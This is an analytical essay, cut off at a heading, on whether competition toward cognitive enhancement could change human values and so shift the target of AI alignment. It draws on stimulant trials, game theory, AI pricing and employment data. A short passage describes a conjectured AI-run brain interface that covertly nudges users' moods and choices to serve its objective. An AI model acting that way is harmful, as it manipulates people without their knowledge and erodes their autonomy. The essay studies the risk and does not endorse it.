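# Competitive pressure toward cognitive enhancement and the drift of human values

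## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Cognitive enhancement is a healthy person's use of a drug, device, implant or software to think or work better. One reason people take it up is that their competitors already have. Suppose that Ana, a freelance translator, learns that everyone who bids against her takes a pill that keeps them concentrating for eleven hours a day. She would rather not take it, because she likes to stop at five and sings in a choir on Thursdays. But her rivals deliver sooner and charge less, and after losing three contracts in a row she starts taking the pill. What will she want after five years of taking it?

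She might want what she wanted before, and put up with the pill as other people put up with a long commute. Or she might have stopped missing the choir and started to think that translators who finish at five are not quite serious. If the second outcome is common, and many people are in Ana's position, then competition can change what a whole society cares about without anybody deciding that it should. That would matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, because those values would have changed.

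The worry is a chain of four claims:

1. Competition creates pressure to enhance.
2. People give in to the pressure.
3. The aid changes what its users want, as well as what they can do.
4. AI systems aimed at human values then follow the change.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. Ana's pill might not work, in which case her rivals have no edge and she has nothing to keep up with. Translators might refuse it, or a professional body might ban it. It might lengthen her day and leave her wishes alone. And the AI systems of her time might have a target that stays put when she changes. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, and treats the four as independent, should put the whole chain at about 41%. (They probably aren't independent: a pill that makes people want to work is also one that employers have more reason to press on them.)

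Six cases follow: stimulant drugs, an imagined pill that makes people want to work, brain implants, AI assistants in the workplace, the prehistoric spread of farming, and an imagined economy of uploaded minds, meaning minds copied from human brains into computers. For each case, we check whether all four claims hold and, if not, which one fails.

### Drugs, software and implants

Writers define enhancement differently. Erler and Forlini (2020), in *Neuroenhancement*, distinguish a broad sense, which includes education, meditation, exercise and coffee, from a narrow one that covers only biomedical means such as drugs and brain stimulation. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, reserve the word for technology that takes someone's functioning past the normal range or adds a capacity that people normally lack. They consider a calculator a mere tool because it multiplies for us without improving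 our own arithmetic. They use a wider term, intellectual augmentation, for anything that improves decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person.

The wide sense is more useful for a question about competition. A rival with better software takes Ana's contract just as surely as a rival with a better memory, so software counts as enhancement here. Erler and Müller's distinction still matters for claim 3, because a drug or implant that acts on the brain can affect someone's wishes more directly than a computer program can.

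AI-mediated cognition is thinking, writing or deciding in which an AI system supplies part of the reasoning or wording. Ana would be doing it if she had a model draft each translation and then corrected it. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how repeated use might gradually change a person's beliefs, confidence thresholds, ways of interpreting things, and habits of delegating and checking, often without the person noticing. In one of its examples, someone first uses an AI system to explore arguments and later shares AI-supported political claims in public without verifying them. This person's beliefs and habits have changed, but their values may not have. Someone can stop checking facts and still care about the truth, although after enough years of not checking, it becomes doubtful how much they care.

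A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, and in some versions also stimulates it. Some require surgeons to implant electrodes. Others read the brain from outside. Erler and Müller report that some Chinese schools tried out a headband that the company BrainCo designed to show teachers how attentive their pupils were. Only a device that also stimulates the brain has a direct means of changing what its wearer wants. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers an interface run by an AI model that maximises something like speed or engagement. The model might learn to nudge the user's moods or choices in ways that serve its objective, and the user might never notice, or might explain the result as their own decision. This scenario is conjecture, but it combines claim 3 and a failure of alignment in a single device.

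### Wanting, valuing and drifting

An aid can act on ability, which is what someone can do, or on motive, which is what moves them to do it. Erler and Forlini similarly distinguish cognitive enhancement, which targets capacities such as memory and attention, from affective enhancement, which targets mood, personality and motivation. In practice the two overlap. Erler and Forlini note that some users of "smart drugs" attribute part of their extra output to better motivation and energy. A pill bought for concentration may therefore work partly by making dull tasks more appealing.

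Enhancement can increase someone's drive for an afternoon without changing their outlook on life, and there is little evidence about longer-lasting effects. Racine, Sattler and Boehlen (2021), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, criticize researchers for measuring narrow cognitive functions and paying little attention to the rest of the user's life. Among other studies, they call for surveys of people's motivation before they start to enhance, soon afterwards, and in the long run. These would bear directly on claim 3.

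Preferences (what someone would choose) also differ from values (what someone thinks worth choosing). Ana may choose work over the choir every Thursday while still believing that the choir is the better way to spend an evening. In that case, only her preferences have changed. Her diary would look the same if her values had changed too, so claim 3 is hard to establish from records of what people do.

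Value drift is a lasting change in what a person or population cares about that comes from something other than their own reflection. Ana's values drift if the pill makes long days pleasant and her opinion of short days sinks as a result, without her ever having considered the matter. A mood that wears off with the drug is not drift, because it doesn't last. Learning a new fact is not drift either. If Ana quits the choir because she finds out that its good conductor has left, her values are the same, since she still wants good singing. The definition also excludes changes that come from reflection, as when Ana compares her two lives and concludes that translation matters more to her than she had admitted.

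Reflection is hard to separate from drift, because people reflect with the minds they have, and a pill that alters what feels rewarding also alters what they draw on when they reflect. Ana's approval afterwards can't settle the matter by itself, because the pill has changed her. Drift isn't bad by definition either, since people can drift into kindness. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, sorts changes in human values by legitimacy and concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

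A population's values can drift by two routes. In modification, the same people change what they want, as when Ana and thousands like her come to care less about their evenings. In selection, people who already want other things become more numerous or influential. For example, an agency might have 100 translators, 20 of whom put work before everything else. Each year ten of the others leave, tired of falling behind, and the agency replaces them with people who share the outlook of the 20. After four years, 60 of the 100 put work first, although nobody has changed their mind. Surveys of the whole agency would show a large shift in values over that time, while surveys that followed individuals would show none.

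Claim 3, as worded above, describes modification. Selection can replace it in the chain, and the question is then whether the aid favours people with particular values, which it could do without changing anyone. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that when one group gains an advantage, the others either adopt what it does or lose resources to it. But a group can adopt a rival's technology without adopting its values, so modification needs a further step that selection does not.

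### What AI systems are aimed at

An alignment target is what the makers of an AI system mean it to serve, such as instructions, preferences or idealised values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) reviews the possible targets, and the problems with the simpler ones explain why so many proposals refer to human values. A system that follows instructions literally can, as in the story of King Midas, give users what they asked for but not what they wanted. Intentions may be misinformed or cruel. The preferences that people reveal in their choices may harm them, and hardship may have shaped those preferences, since someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to ask for little. A person's interests leave out what that person owes to others. Gabriel in practice uses "values" to mean people's beliefs about what is good and what ought to be done. Values in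 this sense leave room for all of these considerations and others, such as rights, the welfare of animals and the claims of people not yet born.

A target defined as whatever people value at the time changes when their values change. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls one form of this "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. Großmann's example is that living alongside AI systems may make people more willing to accept AI agency. Ana's case differs slightly because a pill changes the values and the AI system follows them. If the aid is itself an AI assistant, her case is also one of performative target shift.

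Fixing the target in advance would make claim 4 false, but it could also keep people from adapting. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations of many users, each paired with a personal AI assistant that held a model of the user's values, in an environment that changed gradually and occasionally changed suddenly. Strong but static alignment interfered with the users' own adaptation and could lock individuals and groups into values that no longer suited their circumstances. The simulations are deliberately simple. They show that lock-in can happen under such an arrangement, but not how likely it is among real people.

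### Where the question comes from

Claims 1 and 2 come from bioethics. Students have told researchers that they feel at a disadvantage when others may be using drugs to perform better. Erler and Forlini describe a dispute over how much of a problem, if any, this implicit pressure is (it is usually called indirect coercion). A separate dispute is over whether employers may use explicit pressure, usually called direct coercion, to require enhancement of surgeons, pilots or soldiers, whose lapses can kill. Bioethicists have also argued over something like claim 3. According to Racine and colleagues, opponents of enhancement often predict that it will change its users for the worse, while supporters tend to dismiss the idea, and neither side has much data.

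The idea that competition might erode values on a large scale comes from writing on AI and the long-term future. Dafoe calls it value erosion, and *Value erosion*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a July 2019 text by Dafoe with that title. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts from a race to build advanced AI. Each developer has a reason to skimp on safety, because safety takes time that the others may not spend. The same reasoning applies wherever competitors can perform better by giving up something of value, and Dafoe's present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In the long run, competition could spread countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. Dafoe traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, and finds versions of it in the work of the AI researcher Paul Christiano and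 the economist Robin Hanson.

Value erosion is the loss of something people still value, whereas value drift is a change in what they value. For example, competition can remove privacy from a market even if every customer still wants it. When Ana takes the pill and gives up her choir, the loss is erosion if she still misses it. If she no longer does, her values have drifted. Dafoe's everyday examples are of erosion. Only the long-run scenario is about what the surviving agents value, and there values change mainly through selection.

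A common reply to Dafoe is that centuries of rivalry and invention have, on the whole, left people better off. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter that shares its main title with the earlier essay, answers that life did not obviously improve when people took up farming. The gains since the industrial revolution may have depended on machines that made human labour more productive, so that powerful states came to need educated and free citizens. AI that replaces more labour than it assists could end that need. This is a good reason to distrust the last two centuries as a guide, but much weaker evidence that competition will change human values for the worse. Dafoe concedes that the mechanisms need much more work.

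Ana's predicament most resembles one that Christiano describes in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Competition pushes people to become the kind who can win, rather than who they want to be, which is where deliberation would lead them. Rivals who plan to fight now and think later will be different people by the time they start thinking. Christiano hopes that aligned AI systems could eventually do the competing while humans deliberate in peace. In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that peace would help much. Perhaps people deliberate as well as they do only because societies with worse habits of thought lost out, and good habits will decay without that pressure. Wei Dai guessed that bad deliberation would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, and thought competition could prevent only a small part of that loss. If Wei Dai is nearer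 the truth, shielding Ana from her rivals would protect her evenings but wouldn't guarantee that her values change for good reasons.

Few works connect the bioethics of enhancement with the writing on AI. Erler and Müller come close, discussing employers who might make staff wear brain-monitoring headsets and setting out the argument, familiar from Elon Musk, that humans must merge with AI or become obsolete. But their concerns are mostly safety, privacy, fairness and the loss of unused mental skills, so they do not reach claim 4. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) models which aids people might choose to keep up with AI, comparing brain-computer interfaces, lab-grown brain tissue and a combination of the two. It scores each on processing capacity, risk to the user's identity, and the risk that the user's consent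 is no longer authentic. The last two are closely related to value drift. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that genetically enhanced people might be better at solving the alignment problem because of their foresight, planning and mathematical skill, though they would probably speed up AI development too.

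## When competition with AI gives people a reason to enhance

Bea and Carl are equally good at their jobs, and their firm is about to promote one of them. The promotion is worth 100 to the winner, and the loser gets nothing. Either can take an enhancer that guarantees the promotion if the other hasn't taken it. Taking it reduces the user's payoff by 20, counting money, side effects and lost evenings. If neither takes it, each has an even chance and can expect 50. If both take it, the chances are still even and each can expect 50 − 20 = 30. If only one takes it, that person gets 100 − 20 = 80 and the other gets 0.

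| | Carl doesn't enhance | Carl enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Bea doesn't enhance | Bea 50, Carl 50 | Bea 0, Carl 80 |
| Bea enhances | Bea 80, Carl 0 | Bea 30, Carl 30 |

Enhancing leaves Bea 30 better off whatever Carl does. If he abstains, she gets 80 instead of 50, and if he enhances, she gets 30 instead of 0. Carl reasons the same way, so they both enhance and end up with 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has told Bea or Carl to enhance, so the pressure on them is indirect coercion. The benefit of enhancing is a positional advantage, meaning one that lasts only while others lack the same thing.

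This result depends on how much the aid helps and what it costs. Real aids don't guarantee victory, so suppose that an enhanced worker beats an unenhanced one with probability *p*. Enhancing then changes Bea's expected payoff by 100(*p* − ½) − 20, again whatever Carl does, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 70%. At that cost, a drug that raised her chances to 60% would put no pressure on her. Her decision depends on what she believes *p* to be. Erler (2020) points out in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism* that students could feel pressed to take stimulants that did nothing for their grades, as long as enough of them believed the stimulants worked. If the aid cost only 2, Bea would have a reason to use it once *p* rose above 52%, so a low-cost aid can spread even if its advantage is tiny.

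An aid can also bring benefits that don't depend on beating anyone. If these benefits were worth an extra 25 to each user, two enhanced rivals would end up with 55 each, and the dilemma would be gone.

The cost of 20 isn't fixed either, because it depends on what Bea cares about. Perhaps 15 of it comes from the evenings she misses. If she stops missing them after some years on the drug, her cost drops to 5 and she will put her expected payoff at 45, though it is still 30 by her old values. This kind of value drift makes the dilemma look milder to the people in it.

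### Enhancements that go out of date

Bea and Carl compete once, with an enhancer that never improves. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) asks what would happen if enhancements improved about as fast as phones and cameras, so that the best one available looked clunky after five years and might not work at all after ten. People who enhanced in their early twenties would lead for two or three years, and younger people with better enhancements would then keep overtaking them for the rest of their lives. Most people now spend 20 or 30 years near the peak of their abilities relative to others. Sparrow expects people with only two or three such years to compete furiously, and calls the result an "enhanced rat race".

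This race can hurt even people who never wanted to compete. Someone may enhance to get a better memory or a longer life, which are worth having regardless of what other people have. They will still fall behind those born later, and may spend decades wishing they had waited for the next model. An obsolete enhancement can even be worse than none. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. The implant then fails after its manufacturer has gone out of business.

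The argument assumes that enhancements improve quickly and that people can't update the ones they have. If big improvements took decades, people would fall behind their juniors about as gradually as they do now. Sparrow thinks people will probably be unable to update changes made to embryos, implants that only a young brain can learn to use, and devices whose surgery leaves scar tissue that obstructs a replacement. Drugs are easier to replace, although dependence on the old drug could make switching harder. Ana the translator, who takes pills, is therefore less likely to be left behind than a child with an implant.

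Sparrow thinks it could be rational to take such an enhancement if it is on sale and also rational to want it off the market, and that a ban would be justified if most people wanted this. Sparrow argues that a ban could work even though the technology gives its users an advantage, because societies have often left feasible technologies undeveloped or unused, and surgeons and pharmacists already work under licence. This argument works well for implants but poorly for software that anyone can download.

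### When the rival is an AI system

An AI rival speeds up the race, since a new model doesn't have to grow up first. Suppose that Ana and an AI system produce equally good translations at the same price. Each year the price of the AI's work falls to a fraction *r* of what it was, so after *t* years it stands at *r*^*t* times today's level. A pill that lets Ana do 1 + *g* times as much work in a day also lets her cut her price to 1/(1 + *g*) of the old one without losing income. She remains competitive until the two prices meet, which happens after

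*t* = ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1/*r*) years.

If AI prices halve every year, a pill that raises a translator's output by 20% delays the point at which AI undercuts her by ln 1.2 / ln 2 = 0.26 years, or about three months. Doubling her output delays it by one year. The delay is the same whatever the two starting prices are. If AI translation costs eight times as much as hers today, it will undercut her in three years without the pill and in three years and three months with it. To keep pace with falling AI prices for ten years, she would have to double her output ten times, or increase it about a thousandfold.

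Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score with AI on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an AI system that got 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, another did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a similar approach with data from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

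*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead measured how list prices across the whole market changed at constant quality between January 2025 and July 2026. They fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%, but didn't fall at all in the last six months. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following:

| Price trend | *r* | Time bought by a 20% gain | Time bought by doubling output |
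|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every year (illustration) | 0.50 | 3 months | 12 months |
| Zhu, whole market | 0.60 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slower estimate | 0.20 | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, faster estimate | 0.10 | 4 weeks | 3½ months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 0.077 | 26 days | 3 months |

The faster trends are probably closer to Ana's problem, because a client looking for a cheap translation will choose the cheapest model that can do it, whatever models cost on average. But a job involves more than answering a benchmark question. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article noted that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person to sign it off, and expected the total price to fall much more slowly.

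Suppose that half the price of an AI translation pays for the model and half pays for a human checker whose fee stays the same. With model prices falling 13-fold a year, a 20% gain keeps Ana competitive for about two months instead of 26 days. If she doubles her output, AI translation can never undercut her, because its total price can't drop below the checker's half.

Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, though the data were limited. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year because these models are bigger and reason at greater length, so work that only they can do may not get cheaper. Today's prices may also not last, since companies that have cut prices to win customers could raise them again. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the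 trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms pay for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, had fallen 41% since March. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributed the drop to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while the cost of renting AI chips went up.

Even on the slower estimates, though, a modest enhancer keeps a worker competitive for only months against an AI system that can do the whole job. That may justify taking a prescription drug, but hardly brain surgery. Those months also leave little time for anyone's values to change, since Ana would have no reason to keep taking the pill once her contracts had gone.

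### Jobs in which people work with AI

The calculation is different if a person with AI does better work than AI alone. Cheaper AI then lowers Ana's costs instead of undercutting her. It also lowers every other translator's costs, so she is again competing with other people, and a 20% gain in her own part of the work keeps its value until they copy it.

This is the promotion game, and AI is the most obvious enhancer in it. It is cheap, so even a slight advantage is reason enough to use it. Some employers require it rather than leaving the choice to competition. Once all the translators use the same models, using them no longer gives anyone an advantage. Clients will then choose translators for what they add themselves, such as judgement or the patience to check a 300-page contract line by line, which makes a pill for concentration attractive again.

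Erler suggested that automation may make the worry about enhancement irrelevant, since nobody needs to press truck drivers to take modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, if the trucks drive themselves. But Erler also suggested that automation may make enhancement more appealing, because it could help people stay somewhat competitive with machines. This seems unlikely where an AI system can do the whole job, because enhanced workers would struggle to compete with it on price. Where people are still needed, enhancement can be worthwhile, but mainly because it helps them keep up with one another.

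Automating some jobs can also increase competition for the rest, as people who lose their work apply elsewhere. Suppose that ten people want the promotion, instead of just Bea and Carl. If four of them enhance, each of the four can expect 100/4 − 20 = 5, and the other six get nothing. If five enhance, they can expect to break even, and if six do, all six can expect to lose. So about half of the candidates give up. Those who stay in are likely to be the ones who mind enhancing least, perhaps because they never cared much about free evenings. Through this selection, the firm's senior staff would come to be people who already put work first.

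### What has happened to jobs so far

Researchers have looked hardest for signs of replacement among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to that of their peers, after adjusting for other changes at their firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than helps people do it, as one would expect if replacement and partnership affect workers as differently as the arithmetic implies.

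*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, as revised in August 2026, reports that by a simpler measure the gap between exposed young workers and their peers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer people, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. The paper describes the gap but doesn't claim to prove that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when education is taken into account, part of it predates the wide use of generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. 冷眸 adds that AI has taken over tasks through which beginners used to develop their judgement, such as searching for information and writing first drafts. If so, fewer people will acquire the skill that makes a human partner worth paying for.

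Unemployment figures don't show the same pattern. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared the unemployment rate of new US graduates in summer 2026 with the rates for new graduates in earlier summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

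These findings are compatible, because a graduate who can't get a job in software and takes one in a shop widens the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured without adding to unemployment. Neither study measured whether anyone had taken up enhancement in response, so both bear on claim 1 only indirectly. They suggest that if AI is making competition for jobs harder, it is affecting people at the start of their careers first.

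It is uncertain how long people will keep competing for such jobs. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Even if he is right, the other half would remain, and people competing for those jobs would still benefit for years from being better than a human rival. That is much longer than the months in the table, and perhaps long enough for values to drift.

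### What people lose if nobody needs their work

A worker whom AI replaces loses an income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people in general would lose something more. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well at present, they say, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. And these systems can't run without human labour and thought. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. States that needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. (Dafoe's doubt about whether the gains of the industrial era will last rests on a similar thought.)

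If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little to fear from citizens who stop working, and people without wages have little to spend. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge risk losing out to those that don't. The damage would spread to politics and public opinion as companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to influence both. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power, and that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

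One objection is that democracies look after many people who don't work, such as pensioners, who are well served because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections depend on human cooperation, since governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey the law. It is hard to know how well voting would protect a population that had nothing else to bargain with, because no state has ever had such a population. Dependence on labour has never guaranteed good treatment either. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states which relied on it have also committed atrocities, and claim only that this reliance set some limit on the atrocities.

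If they are right, people have a reason to stay useful that the promotion game leaves out. The reason is weak for any one person, because whether Ana takes her pill doesn't affect whether her government needs its citizens. A government or trade union that wanted to keep a whole workforce competitive would have a stronger reason, and a government that acted on it might start to require enhancement. If an AI system could do the whole job, even an enhanced workforce would gain only the months that the price arithmetic allows. Firms and workers who foresee this may not bother with enhancement. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to invest less in human abilities, and put the money into AI, as soon as automation seems likely.

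## Stimulant drugs among students, office workers and military pilots

People took drugs to keep up with their work long before AI could do any of it. Amphetamine (sold as Adderall, among other names) and methylphenidate (Ritalin) treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Modafinil treats narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Healthy people take all three to work longer or better. *Are Better Workers Also Better Humans?*, by Pustovrh, Mali and Arnaldi, reports that these users usually buy the drugs from online pharmacies or other people, or get them from a doctor, sometimes by faking symptoms. These drugs are the closest real products to Ana's pill, and researchers have tested them on healthy volunteers many times.

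### How many people take them, and why

Estimates of use vary widely. *A survey of substance use for cognitive enhancement by university students* (2015) covers 1,572 students in the Netherlands, of whom 1.7% had taken prescription drugs without a prescription to think better and 1.3% had taken illegal drugs for the same purpose. *Addy-ing it all up*, from HECAOD, a centre at Ohio State University that works to prevent drug misuse among students, describes two online surveys of one US campus in 2019, with 1,145 and 2,181 respondents. It puts study drug use there at 14.1%, compared with 11.1% nationally. *Adderall is Definitely Not a Drug* (DeSantis and Hane, 2010) gives an older figure of 34% for one American university.

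Some of this variation comes from the way researchers ask, since many people won't admit to taking drugs illegally. The randomised response technique makes it impossible to tell whether a particular yes is an admission. In one version, each respondent secretly rolls a die, says yes on a one or a two whatever the truth is, and otherwise answers honestly. If 420 out of 900 people say yes, about 300 of them did so because of the die. The other 120 come from the 600 who answered honestly, so the estimate is 20%.

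*Life context of pharmacological academic performance enhancement among university students* (Hildt, Lieb and Franke, 2014) cites a survey of this kind in which 20% of students had used drugs from a pharmacy, a category that includes more than stimulants, to improve their academic performance in the past year. Franke and other colleagues also surveyed 1,145 surgeons. When asked directly, 8.9% said they had used a prescription or illegal drug at least once to think better, while the randomised technique gave an estimate of around 20%. Good figures for office workers are harder to find, and Pustovrh and colleagues note that little research has looked at how these drugs and the modern workplace affect each other.

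Competition seems to be one of several causes of stimulant use. DeSantis and Hane report that use is higher at colleges with more competitive admissions. Rivalry may explain this, but students at such colleges may also have more money and more classmates with pills to sell. HECAOD's *Undergraduate students ambivalent about nonmedical use of prescription stimulants* summarises interviews with 35 students at a selective college, many of whom thought about their education in market terms.

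Students who explain their own use cite workload more than rivals. In *Neuroenhancement in French and Romanian University Students, Motivations and Associated Factors* (2021), 69.3% of users wanted to stay awake, 55.5% to concentrate better and 40.9% to reduce stress. A heavy workload can result from competition, because students who expect to be ranked have a reason to study more than others. But Sattler and von dem Knesebeck, who followed people over time, found in 2022 that a growing workload predicted misuse of prescription drugs only among those already overcommitted to their jobs. If that is typical, the people who use these drugs are mostly those who already put work first. Any advantage the drugs gave would then increase those people's influence, and values would drift by selection.

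Hildt and colleagues interviewed 18 students in Mainz, Germany, who had used stimulants to study. Several named pressure to perform as their main reason, and one wanted to beat the other students and get a well-paid job. Others took the drugs to have time left for other things, including one who said they had let him start a career in music while he stayed at university.

Even the 20% estimates imply that four in five people abstain despite the pressure. Perhaps the drugs help too little to be worth taking. Bea would need a better than 70% chance of winning, and no stimulant is likely to raise a rested person's chances that high.

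### Go pills

Pilots in the US Air Force have faced more direct pressure. For long missions, the Air Force issued them dextroamphetamine tablets, known as go pills. A pilot first tried the drug on the ground under a flight surgeon's supervision and then signed a consent form. The form described taking the pills as voluntary, but it also stated that if a pilot declined the drug when the situation seemed to call for it, the commander could, on the flight surgeon's advice, declare that pilot unfit for the mission.

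A pilot could therefore refuse without breaking an order but might lose the flight, and pilots build their careers on flying. This is close to direct coercion even though nobody has to swallow anything. (Whether such pressure is wrong depends partly on the lives at stake, which the next section takes up.)

The practice became widely known after April 2002, when two American pilots bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, Afghanistan, and killed four. The pilots' lawyers argued that the Air Force had pressed the pilots to take go pills and that the drug might have impaired their judgement. The Air Force denied that the pills were to blame. In 2003 it approved modafinil for some missions. Modafinil also keeps people awake but has a lower risk of abuse. By 2012 the Air Force's special operations command no longer approved dextroamphetamine as a go pill.

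### Staying awake and thinking better

The Air Force wants its pilots to fly as well in the ninth hour as in the first, which is easier for a drug to achieve than making a rested pilot fly better. Suppose Ana translates 500 words an hour when rested and 300 at the end of a night without sleep. A drug that raises her rested rate to 600 improves her normal performance, whereas one that only raises her tired rate to 450 prevents most of the decline. The second drug still gives her an advantage over her rivals, because she can now do paid work during hours when she used to sleep.

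There is good evidence that these drugs prevent decline. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, cite a review that found clear evidence that a single dose of modafinil improves memory and executive function (such as planning and self-control) in people who are short of sleep. In rested people, the review found improvements on some tasks, no effect on many, and occasional harm. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that modafinil consistently improves attention whether or not people have slept, but that it may impair creative and flexible thinking.

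Amphetamine and methylphenidate do little for rested people. Maslen and colleagues report that both help people remember what they have studied if the test comes more than an hour later, but not sooner. In *Enhancement stimulants*, Ilieva and Farah (2013) describe their earlier trial of Adderall, which found no effect on any of many measures of memory, intelligence, creativity and executive function. The trial was too small to detect a slight benefit, so they concluded only that any effect was no more than small. Hildt and colleagues report that participants who took the drug nevertheless thought they had done better. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of amphetamine, methylphenidate and modafinil and again found mostly small effects.

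Students seem to use these drugs much as pilots do. Many of those in Mainz took them to study through the night before an exam, or for twelve hours at a stretch. Only two of the 18 were confident that their grades had improved. One of them reported feeling fine after a day on amphetamine, worse after two days and shattered on the third, and could no longer take it more than once or twice a month.

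### The knapsack trial

Real work is often hard because many choices depend on one another, and ordinary tests of memory or reaction time may miss this. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, therefore tested all three drugs on the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg. A lamp weighs 6 kg and is worth 12, while a radio and a clock each weigh 5 kg and are worth 9. The lamp has the most value per kilogram, but if it goes in first, nothing else fits and the total is 12. Leaving it out makes room for the radio and the clock, together worth 18. The problems in the trial had 10 or 12 items, and 12 items can be combined in 4,096 ways.

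Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took one of four treatments, in random order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. These doses are high by clinical standards and typical of people who take the drugs occasionally without a prescription. The capsules looked identical, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which was which. Ninety minutes after each dose, the participants attempted eight knapsack problems, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

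Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference to that. But on the drugs they worked harder, and the average value of what they packed fell slightly. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved about six more items in or out of the bag per attempt, and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. With all three drugs, each move added less value than on the placebo, a drop as large as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants' first full bag also contained fewer of the right items, which suggests they were choosing less systematically.

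Bowman and colleagues also found that people whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers rose above it. Unusually good or bad scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but the researchers reject this explanation because the order of the drugs was random. A random order doesn't remove that effect, since someone who had a lucky day on the placebo would probably have a more ordinary one on any other visit. But luck alone would bring the best performers back to average, not below it. The finding also calls for caution because people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways.

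The trial also can't show what happens to regular users, because each participant took each drug only once and had never used drugs of this kind. Modafinil takes two to four hours to reach its peak in the blood, so the 90-minute wait may have been too short. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025), a later trial of methylphenidate, gave more encouraging results. It tested people on learning which responses earn rewards, a task that depends less on planning.

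A drug that lowers someone's hourly output can still help them compete if it lets them work longer. If Ana translates 500 words an hour for eight hours, she produces 4,000 words. If a drug cuts her rate to 450 but keeps her going for eleven hours, she produces 4,950, or 24% more. The extra hours help because she can translate a page at a time. They wouldn't help with a problem like the knapsack, where more hours of less systematic searching may not find a better solution. These drugs therefore seem best suited to long tasks that can be done in small parts, which AI systems also increasingly do.

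### Why people on stimulants work harder

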